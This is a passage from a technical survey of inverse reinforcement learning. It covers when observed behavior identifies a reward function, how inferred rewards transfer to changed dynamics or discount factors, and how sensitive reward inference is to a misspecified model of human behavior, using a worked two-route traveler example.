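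The result for optimal agents also requires the observer to see every optimal action. If the traveler always takes the first exit, which gives 1.8, the observer can't tell whether the other two also give 1.8 and she ignores them out of habit, or whether they give nothing. If they give nothing and the observer chooses a reward under which all three tie, a machine that maximizes this reward may drive her to a worthless exit. Skalse and Abate exclude this case by assuming that the demonstrator sometimes takes each optimal action. Metelli and colleagues don't make this assumption, so the penalty on untaken actions in their formula can be 0.

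All of these cases fit one formula, *r*(*s*, *a*) = *D*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s*) − γE[*V*(*s′*)], with *V* free and *D* depending on the behavior model:

| Demonstrator | What the observer knows about *D* | What behavior settles in that environment |
|---|---|---|
| MCE | α times the log of the action's probability | The order of all policies |
| Boltzmann-rational | 1/β times the log of the action's probability relative to the most frequent action's | The order of all policies |
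| Optimal, takes every optimal action | 0 for optimal actions, some negative number for the rest | Which policies are optimal |
| Optimal, may skip some optimal actions | 0 for the actions taken, 0 or less for the rest | That the observed policy is optimal |

### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer can shrink the set of possible rewards by assuming, as Ng and Russell did, that rewards depend only on where the agent is. Cao and colleagues worked out when this is enough for an MCE agent. Unlike the general model, this assumption can conflict with observed behavior. For example, if two of the exits led to the same place and the traveler used one more than the other, no state-only reward could explain her preference.

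When a state-only reward fits the behavior, its uniqueness depends on how the environment connects its states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state. If moves are deterministic, behavior identifies a state-only reward up to an added constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. With random moves, the same holds if each state has enough distinct actions for the agent to steer independently among the possible next states.

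The two-route problem fails the test. In the version where each place has its own reward, everyone who reaches the second state must continue to an exit, and the second state and the exits can be reached only by that route. Raising the reward of every exit by 1 and lowering that of the second state by 0.9 doesn't change what the traveler does. So even under this assumption, her behavior doesn't show whether she likes the road or the exits.

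The observer could separate the two rewards if a path also led from the second state to the end of the short road, where the reward is known to be 1. The traveler would then choose directly between that place and the exits, and the observer could infer the exits' reward from how often she chose each. Subtracting that reward from the value of the long route would give the reward of the second state. This works only if she has no preferences among the actions themselves, such as a dislike of turning left.

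### Deadlines and different discount factors

An observer can learn more about a reward, without restricting its form, by watching agents pursue it under different conditions. Cao and colleagues consider two MCE agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition functions. Each agent's policy gives one version of the formula for *r*, and equating the two gives linear equations in the two unknown value functions, with one equation for each state-action pair and two unknowns for each state. If the agents' actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways, the reward is unique up to a constant.

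Suppose a second traveler has the same reward as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. If the exits give 1.8 and the road gives nothing, she goes long on 61% of trips. If the road gives 1.62 and the exits give nothing, she goes long on 76%, because she doesn't have to wait for her reward. The first traveler goes long on 83.3% of trips in both cases, so only the second traveler's behavior shows which reward is right.

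*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. Observing a second agent does not resolve an ambiguity if one potential for the first agent and another for the second change the reward in exactly the same way. For example, suppose there is a bonus for standing at the junction. Both travelers collect it once, at the start of the trip, whatever they do, so their behavior does not reveal it.

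A second discount factor is always enough for noisy versions of linear-quadratic problems like Kalman's. In general, though, the equations may be nearly redundant, and then small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. The observer also has to know both discount factors and be sure that the two agents want the same things. Rust's trouble in estimating even one suggests that people's discount factors are hard to learn.

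A deadline can serve the same purpose as the second agent. Kuno Kim and coauthors (2021) studied MCE agents in deterministic environments with a fixed number of steps and an unchanging reward function. An agent with one step left has no future to consider, so it behaves as if its discount factor were 0. If the traveler knew that her trip would end right after the junction, she would take the long way on 27% of trips when she cares about the exits and on 65% when she likes the road.

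Cao and colleagues extended the result to random environments and to tasks that end with a known final reward. The agent must be able to reach every state from its starting point in the same number of steps, and its possible paths must differ enough in how long they spend in each state. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state and has time to reach every other state. Two loops through the starting state are also enough if their lengths share no common factor and the deadline is long enough. In their example, state A leads to B or C, C leads to B, and B leads back to A. The loops take two and three steps, and seven steps are enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

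Some environments never satisfy these conditions. If someone alternates between home and the office every day whatever else she does, a bonus of *c* at home and a penalty of *c*/γ at the office cancel out, so an observer can't detect either from her choices. The traveler's original problem doesn't satisfy the conditions either, because she never returns to the junction. If the reward may change from step to step, a deadline doesn't help, since the observer can again choose any value function for each step.

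### Continuous states and actions

The results so far assume a finite list of states and actions, which excludes continuous quantities such as the angle of a steering wheel or the position of a car. In 2026, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extended the MCE result to very general state and action spaces, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards that can differ at each step. In this setting, two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and changes on events with probability zero.

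In a continuous space, many events have zero probability. The chance that a driver turns the wheel to exactly 10 degrees is zero, so a huge reward for that exact angle alone would not affect her driving. A more realistic example is a region that the environment never lets the agent enter, where the reward can also take any value without affecting behavior. An MCE agent spreads some probability over all its actions whatever its reward, so the same events have zero probability for all MCE agents in the same environment. The observer can therefore work out where the reward can vary freely without knowing anything about the agent's goals.

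The same paper gives a practical test for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The combinations of weights that behavior cannot identify are exactly the directions in which the average training loss has no curvature, and these directions do not depend on the true weights. If the traveler's reward has one weight for the road and one for the exits, the loss does not change when the exits' weight rises by 1 for every 0.9 that the road's weight falls. An observer can calculate this ratio from the map and the discount factor before watching any trips.

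## 2016 to 2026: using an inferred reward in a changed environment

An observer can predict what the traveler will do at the same junction from a record of how often she takes each route, without knowing her reward. The reward becomes useful when something changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the rate much. Past sales are therefore weak evidence of what people would buy under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on gasoline would make most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

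Such a forecast can go wrong if several rewards fit the old behavior but imply different behavior in the new situation. For example, the traveler's behavior fits equally well with the original reward, in which the road gives 0 and each exit gives 1.8, and the moved reward, in which going long gives 1.62 at once and the exits give 0. A toll of 0.5 on the long road lowers the value of going long from 1.62 to 1.12 under both, because adding the same known amount to two rewards doesn't change the difference between them. But if the rewards at the exits fall by half, going long is worth 0.81 under the original reward, which is less than the 1 from going short, while it is still worth 1.62 under the moved reward.

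### Changes in the dynamics or the discount factor

Suppose a landslide blocks the long road, so that going long ends the trip immediately. Going long then gives 0 under the original reward, so the traveler should go short, but it still gives 1.62 under the moved reward, so she should go long. If the original reward is the true one, a navigation system that used the moved reward would reduce her reward by 1 on every trip.

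This doesn't contradict the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved that potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies under any dynamics. Their theorem applies if the 1.62 is a reward for arriving at the second state. After the landslide nobody arrives there, so taking the long road would earn nothing and both rewards would favor the short road. But the observer has only seen "long" lead to the second state, so can't tell whether the 1.62 is for arriving there or for choosing the road.

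The same two rewards lead a less patient traveler to different choices on the undamaged road. With a discount factor of 0.5, taking the long road is worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 under the original reward and 1.62 under the moved one, so the traveler takes the short road in the first case and the long road in the second. Skalse and Abate explain that potential shaping can bring a reward forward only by shrinking it to make up for discounting, and that an amount calculated for one discount factor is wrong for another. Here the error is (0.9 − 0.5) × 1.8 = 0.72, the difference between 0.9 and 1.62.

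Skalse and Abate proved general theorems about both problems. If a behavior model's policy stays the same under next-state redistribution, then for any two environments with different transition probabilities, some pair of rewards produces identical behavior in the first environment but has different optimal policies in the second. If the model's policy stays the same under potential shaping, then for any two different discount factors, some pair of rewards produces identical behavior under the first but has different optimal policies under the second, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The optimal, Boltzmann-rational and MCE models all satisfy both conditions, so a reward learned with any of them is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies after either kind of change.

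Skalse and colleagues proved a stronger result for changes in dynamics. Wherever the transition probabilities differ, the expected reward in the new environment could be any number. Behavior reveals only the average reward over next states, weighted by the old probabilities, and the new environment weights the same rewards differently. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so one can always choose rewards that keep the old average fixed and give the new average any value.

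When the long road is open on half the days, a bonus of 10 for finding it open and a penalty of 10 for finding it closed cancel out on average. So do a penalty of 10 for finding it open and a bonus of 10 for finding it closed. If repairs raise the share of open days to 60%, the first pair adds 2 to the average value of taking the long road and the second subtracts 2, and either change is enough to determine which road looks better.

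Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where each move is equally likely to take the agent straight ahead, diagonally left or diagonally right. One reward function gives 1 for moving right, wherever the agent lands. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for moving right. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first encourages moving right and the second discourages it.

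This stronger result requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on states and actions, redistribution is impossible, but potential shaping can still cause problems, as in the landslide example. In 2023, Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour showed that for such rewards, a guarantee covering new dynamics requires knowing the reward up to an added constant.

These theorems rule out a guarantee, but an observer might still pick a reward that transfers well. Skalse and colleagues point out that when the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias toward some rewards over others. Researchers have since looked for better ways to choose a reward, either by collecting more informative behavior or by assuming more about the reward.

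### Choosing what the demonstrator faces

Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two data sources reduces ambiguity about the reward whenever each source rules out some rewards that the other allows. But most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so they suggested collecting data from several environments.

Amin and Singh had already proposed letting the observer choose the environments, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They distinguished representational ambiguity, which they consider superficial, from experimental ambiguity, which remains because the observer has watched the agent in too few environments. Well-chosen experiments can remove the experimental ambiguity.

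In the two-route problem, for example, suppose the traveler is optimal, and the observer knows that going short gives 1, that the road gives 0 and that the exits give at most 10. If she goes long, the observer learns only that the exits give between 1.11 and 10. Now suppose the observer can alter the long road so that it reaches the exits with probability *p* and otherwise gives nothing. If each exit gives *x*, the traveler goes long only when 0.9*px* exceeds 1.

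| Chance of reaching the exits | She goes long if the exits give more than | Her choice | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 5.56 | Short | 1.11 to 5.56 |
| 1/3 | 3.33 | Short | 1.11 to 3.33 |
| 1/2 | 2.22 | Short | 1.11 to 2.22 |
| 2/3 | 1.67 | Long | 1.67 to 2.22 |

Each experiment halves the range, so even a very precise estimate takes few experiments. An observer can also run a different comparison in each state of the same environment, so the number of environments needn't grow in proportion to the number of unknown rewards. With *d* unknown rewards and a permitted error of ε, Amin and Singh's method needs on the order of log(*d*/ε) environments.

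That result requires an agent that acts optimally on the same reward throughout, and an observer with complete control over the dynamics, which few observers have. Amin and Singh also gave a method for an observer who can choose only from a limited list of environments and sees only a few demonstrations in each. At each step, the method picks the environment expected to eliminate the largest volume of possible rewards, and they proved that this greedy rule is nearly optimal. In a simulated maze, it did much better than methods that learned from a single environment.

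*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers using several tasks to do well on tasks the observer hasn't seen. Earlier work had mostly used data from several environments to reproduce behavior in those same environments. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also has the observer choose a sequence of environments. It contrasts this with earlier active methods, in which the observer requests more demonstrations in particular states, mainly because it is unsure what the expert does there. Such requests can't distinguish the original reward from the moved one, because the traveler behaves the same under both in every state of the original environment. However, each new environment takes up a human expert's time, and choosing an uninformative one wastes that time.

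### Two demonstrators under different conditions

An observer who can't run experiments may still find two demonstrators with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics. Cao and colleagues showed that observing both can be enough to identify the reward of maximum causal entropy (MCE) agents up to a constant. In 2022, Paul Rolland and coauthors gave a test for whether two such demonstrators are enough.

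Let $P^{(1)}_a$ and $P^{(2)}_a$ contain the next-state probabilities for action *a* in the two environments, and let *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub> be the agents' unknown soft values. Equating the rewards implied by the two policies gives

$$\big(I-\gamma_1P^{(1)}_a\big)V_1-\big(I-\gamma_2P^{(2)}_a\big)V_2=\alpha\log\frac{\pi_2(a\mid\cdot)}{\pi_1(a\mid\cdot)}\quad\text{for every }a.$$

With *S* states, these equations have 2*S* unknowns. The rank of the system is the number of independent constraints the equations place on these unknowns. It is at most 2*S* − 1, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behavior. If the rank reaches 2*S* − 1, only that constant remains unknown. The observer can calculate the rank from the two transition functions and discount factors before seeing any behavior.

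The two-route problem has three states, counting the end of the trip, so the highest possible rank is 5. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the actual rank is 4, so the two travelers' behavior doesn't rule out a bonus for standing at the junction. Such a bonus would affect what they should do if a new road let them return to the junction, but not if every new trip still started there and never came back. Rolland and coauthors also gave conditions under which the data are enough to train an optimal agent for one particular new environment, even though the reward isn't unique.

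The rank test assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that passing it doesn't guarantee transfer when the observer has only a finite set of demonstrations. The travelers show why. If the first has a discount factor of 0.9 and the second has γ<sub>2</sub>, and the observer knows the reward for going short, the difference between the log odds of their going long is

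$$(0.9-\gamma_2)(x+\ln 3),$$

where *x* is the reward at each exit. The observer has to divide the measured difference by 0.9 − γ<sub>2</sub> to find *x*. After 1,000 trips by each traveler, a typical error in the measured difference is about 0.1. If γ<sub>2</sub> is 0.5, this becomes an error of about 0.25 in *x*. If γ<sub>2</sub> is 0.89, it becomes an error of about 10, although the rank is the same in both cases.

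Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure how different two sets of transition probabilities are. They proved that demonstrations from at least two experts allow approximate transfer to any new dynamics if the experts' environments are different enough. They also gave a condition under which one expert is enough for small changes in the dynamics. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem, because that theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards that cancel out in the old environment. With rewards of ordinary size, a small change often does little harm. If the long road failed to reach the second state on 5% of trips and gave nothing further on those trips, going long would be worth 1.54 under the original reward and 1.62 under the moved one, so it would still be the better choice under both.

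All of these results require the two demonstrators to have the same reward function. If the less patient traveler also likes the scenery on the long road, the observer will attribute the resulting difference in behavior to the discount factor and infer the wrong reward.

### Assumptions about the form of the reward

When all the behavior comes from one environment, the observer can narrow the possibilities by restricting the reward. In 2017, Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which often uses rewards that depend only on the state. The method trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator and, at the same time, a classifier to distinguish the two. The classifier's score for each transition contains the term

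$$g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The function *h* is meant to absorb any potential shaping, and the observer keeps *g* as the reward. In a deterministic environment, *g* matches the demonstrator's reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state and if chains of links connect all the states, as in the condition of Cao and colleagues. The observer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, but must be able to run the learning policy in the environment.

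Attaching rewards to places solves the landslide problem, because a reward for arriving at the second state disappears when the road no longer goes there. But the observer still can't tell whether the traveler likes the second state or the exits, because the two-route problem fails the linking condition. That would matter if someone built a direct path from the junction to an exit. The path would be worth 1.8 if she likes the exits and nothing if she likes the second state.

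Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study MCE agents whose reward may change from step to step, and make assumptions about how it changes. A deadline alone doesn't help the observer when the reward can change over time.

One of their assumptions is that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm works backward from the deadline, finding the longest stretch that a single unchanging reward can explain. When no single reward fits any longer, it starts a new stretch. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes, in computing time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof also implies that the algorithm places each change, counted back from the deadline, at the earliest time compatible with the policy, so the real change may have come later. If several rewards fit a stretch, the algorithm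 picks one.

Shehab and colleagues also assume that a few features, unknown to the observer, account for the reward at every step. A table with a separate column of rewards for each step therefore has a low rank. Finding the lowest rank directly is hard, so they solve an easier convex problem instead. They report that, in simulated grids, their methods recovered rewards that were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods.

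Both methods require the transition function, the discount factor and either the policy or a good estimate of it. They also rely on the simplest account being the right one. If someone's tastes drift a little every day, her reward changes daily, but the algorithm would describe her tastes as fixed with occasional jumps.

### Acting on the average of the compatible rewards

Sometimes the observer must choose a policy for a new environment after observing behavior in only one, with no good reason to restrict the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) study this problem, possibly with a limit on costs, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They sort existing methods by how they handle the remaining ambiguity.

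Many methods pick any compatible reward and act on it, which works if the choice happens to be right. Lazzati and Metelli call this overly optimistic and cite several experiments in which it generalized badly. A cautious observer can instead choose the policy whose worst loss across all compatible rewards is smallest. This can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. It also requires a limit on the size of the rewards, because otherwise the worst loss is infinite for every policy.

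Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimize the average loss, which turns out to be simple. Let *J<sub>r</sub>*(π) be the expected return of a policy under reward *r*, and let $\bar r$ be the average of the compatible rewards. Expected return is linear in the reward, so

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')-J_r(\pi)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')\Big]-J_{\bar r}(\pi).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the chosen policy, so the best policy on average is the one that maximizes the average reward (the centroid).

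If the original and moved rewards are equally likely, their average, the centroid, assigns 0.81 to the road and 0.9 to each exit. After the landslide, taking the long road is worth 0.81 under the centroid, so the observer should recommend the short road. If the road is open and the traveler has a discount factor of 0.5, taking the long road is worth 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.26, so the observer should recommend it. If the original reward is true, she loses 0.1 by following the second recommendation. Averaging limits the expected loss but doesn't show which reward is correct.

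The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. A common choice is to treat every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others before the observer has seen anything. In the two-route problem, a deterministic policy chooses a road at the junction and an exit at the second state, so there are six deterministic policies. If the rewards for the short road, the long road and each exit are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, each policy that takes the long road has about a 23% chance of being optimal, and each policy that takes the short road has about a 10% chance. The long road has an advantage because an agent that takes it can choose the best of three exits.

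Lazzati and Metelli consider this a bias. They propose weights that make all policies equally likely, derive formulas for the resulting centroids under the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and MCE models, and give an efficient algorithm that estimates them from recorded demonstrations. It is debatable whether equal weights on policies are more neutral, since someone who knows nothing about three exits might reasonably expect the best of them to be better than a single alternative. The observer also has to know which behavior model is correct.

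### Learning the goals of an opponent

In a game, the environment changes whenever another player changes strategy. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. In one example, a ranger decides where to patrol, and a poacher then decides where to hunt. The ranger wants to learn the poacher's reward to choose better patrols.

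Suppose two hunting sites are equally good, and the ranger spends half her time at each. One poacher gets 2 from hunting and loses 2 if he meets the ranger. Another gets 1 from hunting and doesn't care about the ranger. Each site is worth 1 on average to either poacher, so both split their visits evenly, and the ranger can't tell them apart from their visits however long she watches. If she then moves to the first site full time, that site is worth 0 to the first poacher and the other is worth 2. If his choices follow the logit formula with α = 1, he visits the guarded site only 12% of the time, while the second poacher still goes there half the time.

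If the sites may also differ in quality, no single patrol is enough. From the poacher's response to one patrol, the ranger can learn only the difference in value between the sites, which depends on both the difference in quality and the poacher's fear of being caught. With responses to two different patrols, the ranger could work out both. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, an observer who sees responses to only one leader policy can't guarantee a good strategy, whichever policy it is and even with unlimited data.

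The leader therefore chooses policies partly for what the follower's responses will reveal. With *d* features in the follower's reward and *K* rounds of play, the leader's loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to *d*/√*K*, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. In some games, provably no method can improve faster than 1/√*K*. In a simulated anti-poaching problem, choosing patrols this way improved both the estimated reward and the resulting strategy.

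The leader has to know which features the follower cares about and be free to vary its own policy. The follower must give a noisy best response to each policy without planning for later ones. A poacher who realized the patrols were a test could instead avoid a site he likes for a few rounds so that the ranger would leave it unguarded.

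## 2022: when a small modeling error gives a small reward error

Chan and colleagues found that a wrong behavior model can badly distort the inferred reward, and that a roughly right one often does much less harm, but their simulations couldn't show whether this holds in general. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for a general rule in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They argue that if a tiny error in the model can ruin the inferred reward, learning rewards from people seems ill-fated, because nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behavior. If the reward instead gets more accurate as the model does, improving the model is worthwhile. They proved one theorem in support of each possibility.

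### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by a list of parameters θ, such as one weight for each feature of a route. The error in the reward is the squared distance ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² between the inferred parameters and the true ones. They measure the error in the behavior model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in a state *s* is

$$D(s)=\sum_a \pi^{*}(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^{*}(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

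Here π\* is the demonstrator's real policy and π̃ is the policy the model predicts for someone with the same reward. The divergence is 0 when the two agree and large when the demonstrator often takes actions that are very unlikely under the model.

The hyperbolic traveler takes the long route on 47.5% of trips, while a Boltzmann model with β = 1 and the true reward of 1.8 at the exits predicts 65.0%. The divergence at the junction is 0.064. Because it adds up over repeated trips, a record of 100 trips is typically about 600 times as likely under her real policy as under the model.

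### A rare habit that misleads the observer

The negative theorem applies to continuous actions, such as how fast to drive. No matter how small a divergence we allow, some behavior within that limit makes the inferred reward very wrong.

An example with a single recorded action shows how this can happen. Suppose drivers prefer speeds between 0 and 100 km/h, and their actual speeds follow a bell curve around the preferred one with a standard deviation of 5. An observer records a driver at 50 km/h and infers that she prefers 50. Now suppose that once in a million trips, drivers who prefer 100 instead drive at a speed within a window five millionths of a km/h wide, centered on 50. A driver who prefers 50 lands in that window by chance about 0.4 times in a million trips. The record is therefore stronger evidence for a preference of 100, but an observer who doesn't know about this habit still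 infers 50.

The habit changes the behavior of the drivers who have it only slightly, with a divergence of about 0.00005. A narrower window and a proportionally rarer habit would reduce the divergence further without reducing the observer's error. This is possible because an exact speed has a probability density, and even a very rare habit can produce a high density if it is concentrated enough. With a short list of possible actions, a demonstrator can't make one of them much more likely without noticeably changing the divergence.

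Hong and colleagues show that small biases can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. In the driving example, the squared error is 2,500 (50²), a quarter of the largest squared distance between two allowed preferences, 10,000 (100²). A wider range of preferred speeds would allow a larger error.

Real biases are unlikely to look like this. The habit has to match the speed the observer happens to record, and a few more recordings of the same driver at 47 or 52 km/h would expose the error. Hong and colleagues call such biases adversarial and consider their positive result arguably more important. But the example shows that a small divergence does not by itself guarantee a small reward error.

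### A bound from log-concavity

The extra assumption in the positive theorem is strong log-concavity. For every state and action, and for any two parameter lists θ and θ′, the model must satisfy

$$\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta')\le\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)+\nabla_\theta\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)-\frac{c}{2}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

for some positive constant *c*. If we plot the log-probability of an action against the parameters, the curve must bend downward everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature *c*. The theorem then says that

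$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D(s)\big],$$

where the average on the right is over the states that the demonstrator visits.

With unlimited data, the proof is short. Let *L*(θ) be the average log-probability that the model gives to the demonstrator's actions if her parameters are θ. The observer picks the θ̂ that makes *L* largest. *L* is flat at its peak and bends downward at least as fast as the parabola, so

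$$\frac{c}{2}\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert^2\le L(\hat\theta)-L(\theta^{*}).$$

No model can give the demonstrator's actions a higher average log-probability than her real policy does, so replacing *L*(θ̂) with the average of log π\* cannot make the right-hand side smaller. The right-hand side then equals the average divergence, and multiplying both sides by 2/*c* gives the theorem.

The bound can be calculated for an observer who watches only the junction and knows every reward except the one at the exits, which lies between 0 and 4. The observer assumes the traveler is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If *p* is the model's probability for the long road, the log-probability of either road has a curvature of 0.81 × *p*(1 − *p*). This is smallest when the exits give 4 and *p* is 0.93, so *c* is about 0.052 and 2/*c* is about 38. The true reward at the exits is 1.8 in every row.

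| How the traveler really differs from the model | Divergence | Inferred reward at the exits | Real error | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts hyperbolically, *k* = 1 | 0.064 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.57 |
| Thinks the long road reaches the exits half the time | 0.081 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.77 |
| Has a discount factor of 0.8 | 0.0038 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Has a discount factor of 0.89 | 0.00004 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

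The bound is about twice the real error in each case. It limits the squared error, so cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the allowed error in the reward. But for small mistakes, the divergence grows with the square of the gap between real and predicted probabilities, so the allowed error is proportional to that gap.

The bound is much weaker if the observer starts out knowing less about the rewards. If the exits could give anything up to 10, 2/*c* would be about 7,400 and the first row's bound would be 21.7, which is larger than the whole range of possible rewards. The inferred reward would still be 1.0. The bound grows because *c* reflects the least informative reward that the observer considers possible. Travelers whose exits give 9 and those whose exits give 10 almost always go long, so the choice of road hardly distinguishes them. Assuming that mistakes are rare also weakens the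 bound. With β = 10 and exits between 0 and 4, 2/*c* is about 5 billion.

### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues applied the theorem to demonstrators with false beliefs about the dynamics and to short-sighted ones. In both cases, they had to bound the divergence in terms of how wrong the observer is about the demonstrator's beliefs or patience.

For beliefs, let δ be the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the transition probabilities that the demonstrator believes in and those that the observer attributes to her. If rewards lie between 0 and *R*<sub>max</sub>, no state is worth more than *R*<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ), so the expected value of the next state is off by at most δ times that. The same mistake can recur at every later step, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ). For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1, an error of a given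 size in the action values changes any log-probability by at most twice as much. The divergence is therefore at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta.$$

A similar argument works for short-sightedness, with the gap between the real and assumed discount factors in place of δ. In both cases, the upper bound on the reward error shrinks to zero as the model becomes exact.

These limits are more useful for showing the direction of improvement than its size. If the largest reward in a gridworld is 3 and the discount factor γ is 0.98, then 1/(1 − γ)² is 2,500, and δ is multiplied by 2 × 3 × 2,500 = 15,000 before accounting for *c*. With a factor that large, guaranteeing a small reward error would require an extremely accurate model. The real error may be far smaller than the limit, as the traveler's errors are when the exits could give up to 10.

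That is a reason to measure the error directly. Hong and colleagues ran experiments on gridworlds and on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land gently, using both simulated and human data. They report that the results support the theory. Such tests are good evidence that ordinary biases needn't behave like the adversarial ones. They are weaker evidence for strong log-concavity, since the error can shrink with the divergence even where that assumption fails. With human data, unlike simulated data, an experimenter also can't be sure that players pursue only the goal they were given.

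### What strong log-concavity rules out

The assumption is much stronger than it may look. Suppose two different parameter lists, θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>, produce the same policy. Strong log-concavity then implies, for every action,

$$\tilde\pi\Big(a\,\Big|\,s;\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big)\ge\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta_1)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{c}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2\Big).$$

Every action would have to be more probable at the midpoint than at either end, which is impossible because the probabilities add up to 1.

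For example, suppose the observer treats the rewards for the road and for the exits as two unknown parameters. The original reward (0 for the road, 1.8 for each exit) and the moved reward (1.62 and 0) produce the same behavior. With *c* = 0.05, the probabilities of the two roads at the midpoint between these two rewards would have to add up to at least 1.04. But the probabilities at the midpoint are the same as at either end, because going long is still worth 1.62.

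The theorem therefore applies only if the observer has already removed all ambiguity about the reward. Boltzmann-rational and MCE behavior never removes all of it when any reward is possible, because potential shaping always leaves other candidates. The traveler's table avoids the problem by fixing every reward except the one at the exits. If the observer had fixed the road's reward at the wrong value, the true reward would not be among the candidates, and the bound would not limit how far it was from the inferred reward.

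Log-concavity can also fail when behavior does identify the reward. Suppose the second state has just two exits, one giving *x* and the other −*x*. A Boltzmann-rational traveler with β = 1 goes long on 69% of trips whether *x* is 2 or −2, since one exit gives 2 either way. At the midpoint, where *x* is 0, log-concavity requires her to go long at least as often, but she does so on only 27% of trips. Her choice of exit still reveals whether *x* is 2 or −2. Hong and colleagues give their own counterexample and leave open whether strong log-concavity holds in typical problems.

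With unlimited data, however, the proof uses only the curvature of the average *L*(θ), so individual actions may violate the theorem's condition. For MCE agents whose reward is a weighted sum of features, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the average log-likelihood of whole trips, with later steps discounted, has the same gradient as the dual of the MCE problem, which is always concave in the weights. Averaging over whole trips thus removes the kind of failure in the two-exit example. But this requires the observer to have the right transition function, so it doesn't help with false beliefs about the dynamics. It also doesn't remove ambiguity, since *L* is flat between rewards that produce the same behavior.

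### The objections of Skalse and Abate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the assumption of a unique best-fitting reward, which they say is false in most real cases. They also call strong log-concavity "rather opaque" and say Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined. The midpoint argument connects these objections by showing that strong log-concavity requires different parameters to always produce different behavior.

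They also object to measuring the error by the distance between rewards, which can be large even if the rewards differ only in scale. A reward with tiny values is also very close to its own negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order, so an observer could have a very small error by this measure and still get someone's preferences backward.

The first half of this objection does little damage to the theorem, since a bound that exaggerates some harmless errors is still safe to rely on. The second half matters more, but how much depends on the stakes. If the inferred reward is within ε of the true one for every transition, then acting optimally on it lowers the demonstrator's expected return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For example, an observer who infers 1.12 for exits that really give 1.10 will send the traveler down the wrong road, and she will lose 0.01 per trip. When the distance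 between the rewards is small, her absolute loss is small too, but she can still lose most of what is at stake if everything she cares about is worth only a few hundredths. When Skalse and Abate measured the error relative to the stakes and allowed all rewards, they found that no model in which behavior varies continuously with the reward can offer a similar guarantee.

A narrower version of the positive theorem still holds. A small modeling error has a limited effect on the parts of the reward that behavior identifies, provided that behavior varies enough with those parts. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach for entropy-maximizing demonstrators, without assuming that behavior reveals the whole reward. It splits the reward error into directions and shows that the misspecification affects only some of them. The learned reward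 works in new environments about as well as the demonstrator does, apart from the usual estimation error.

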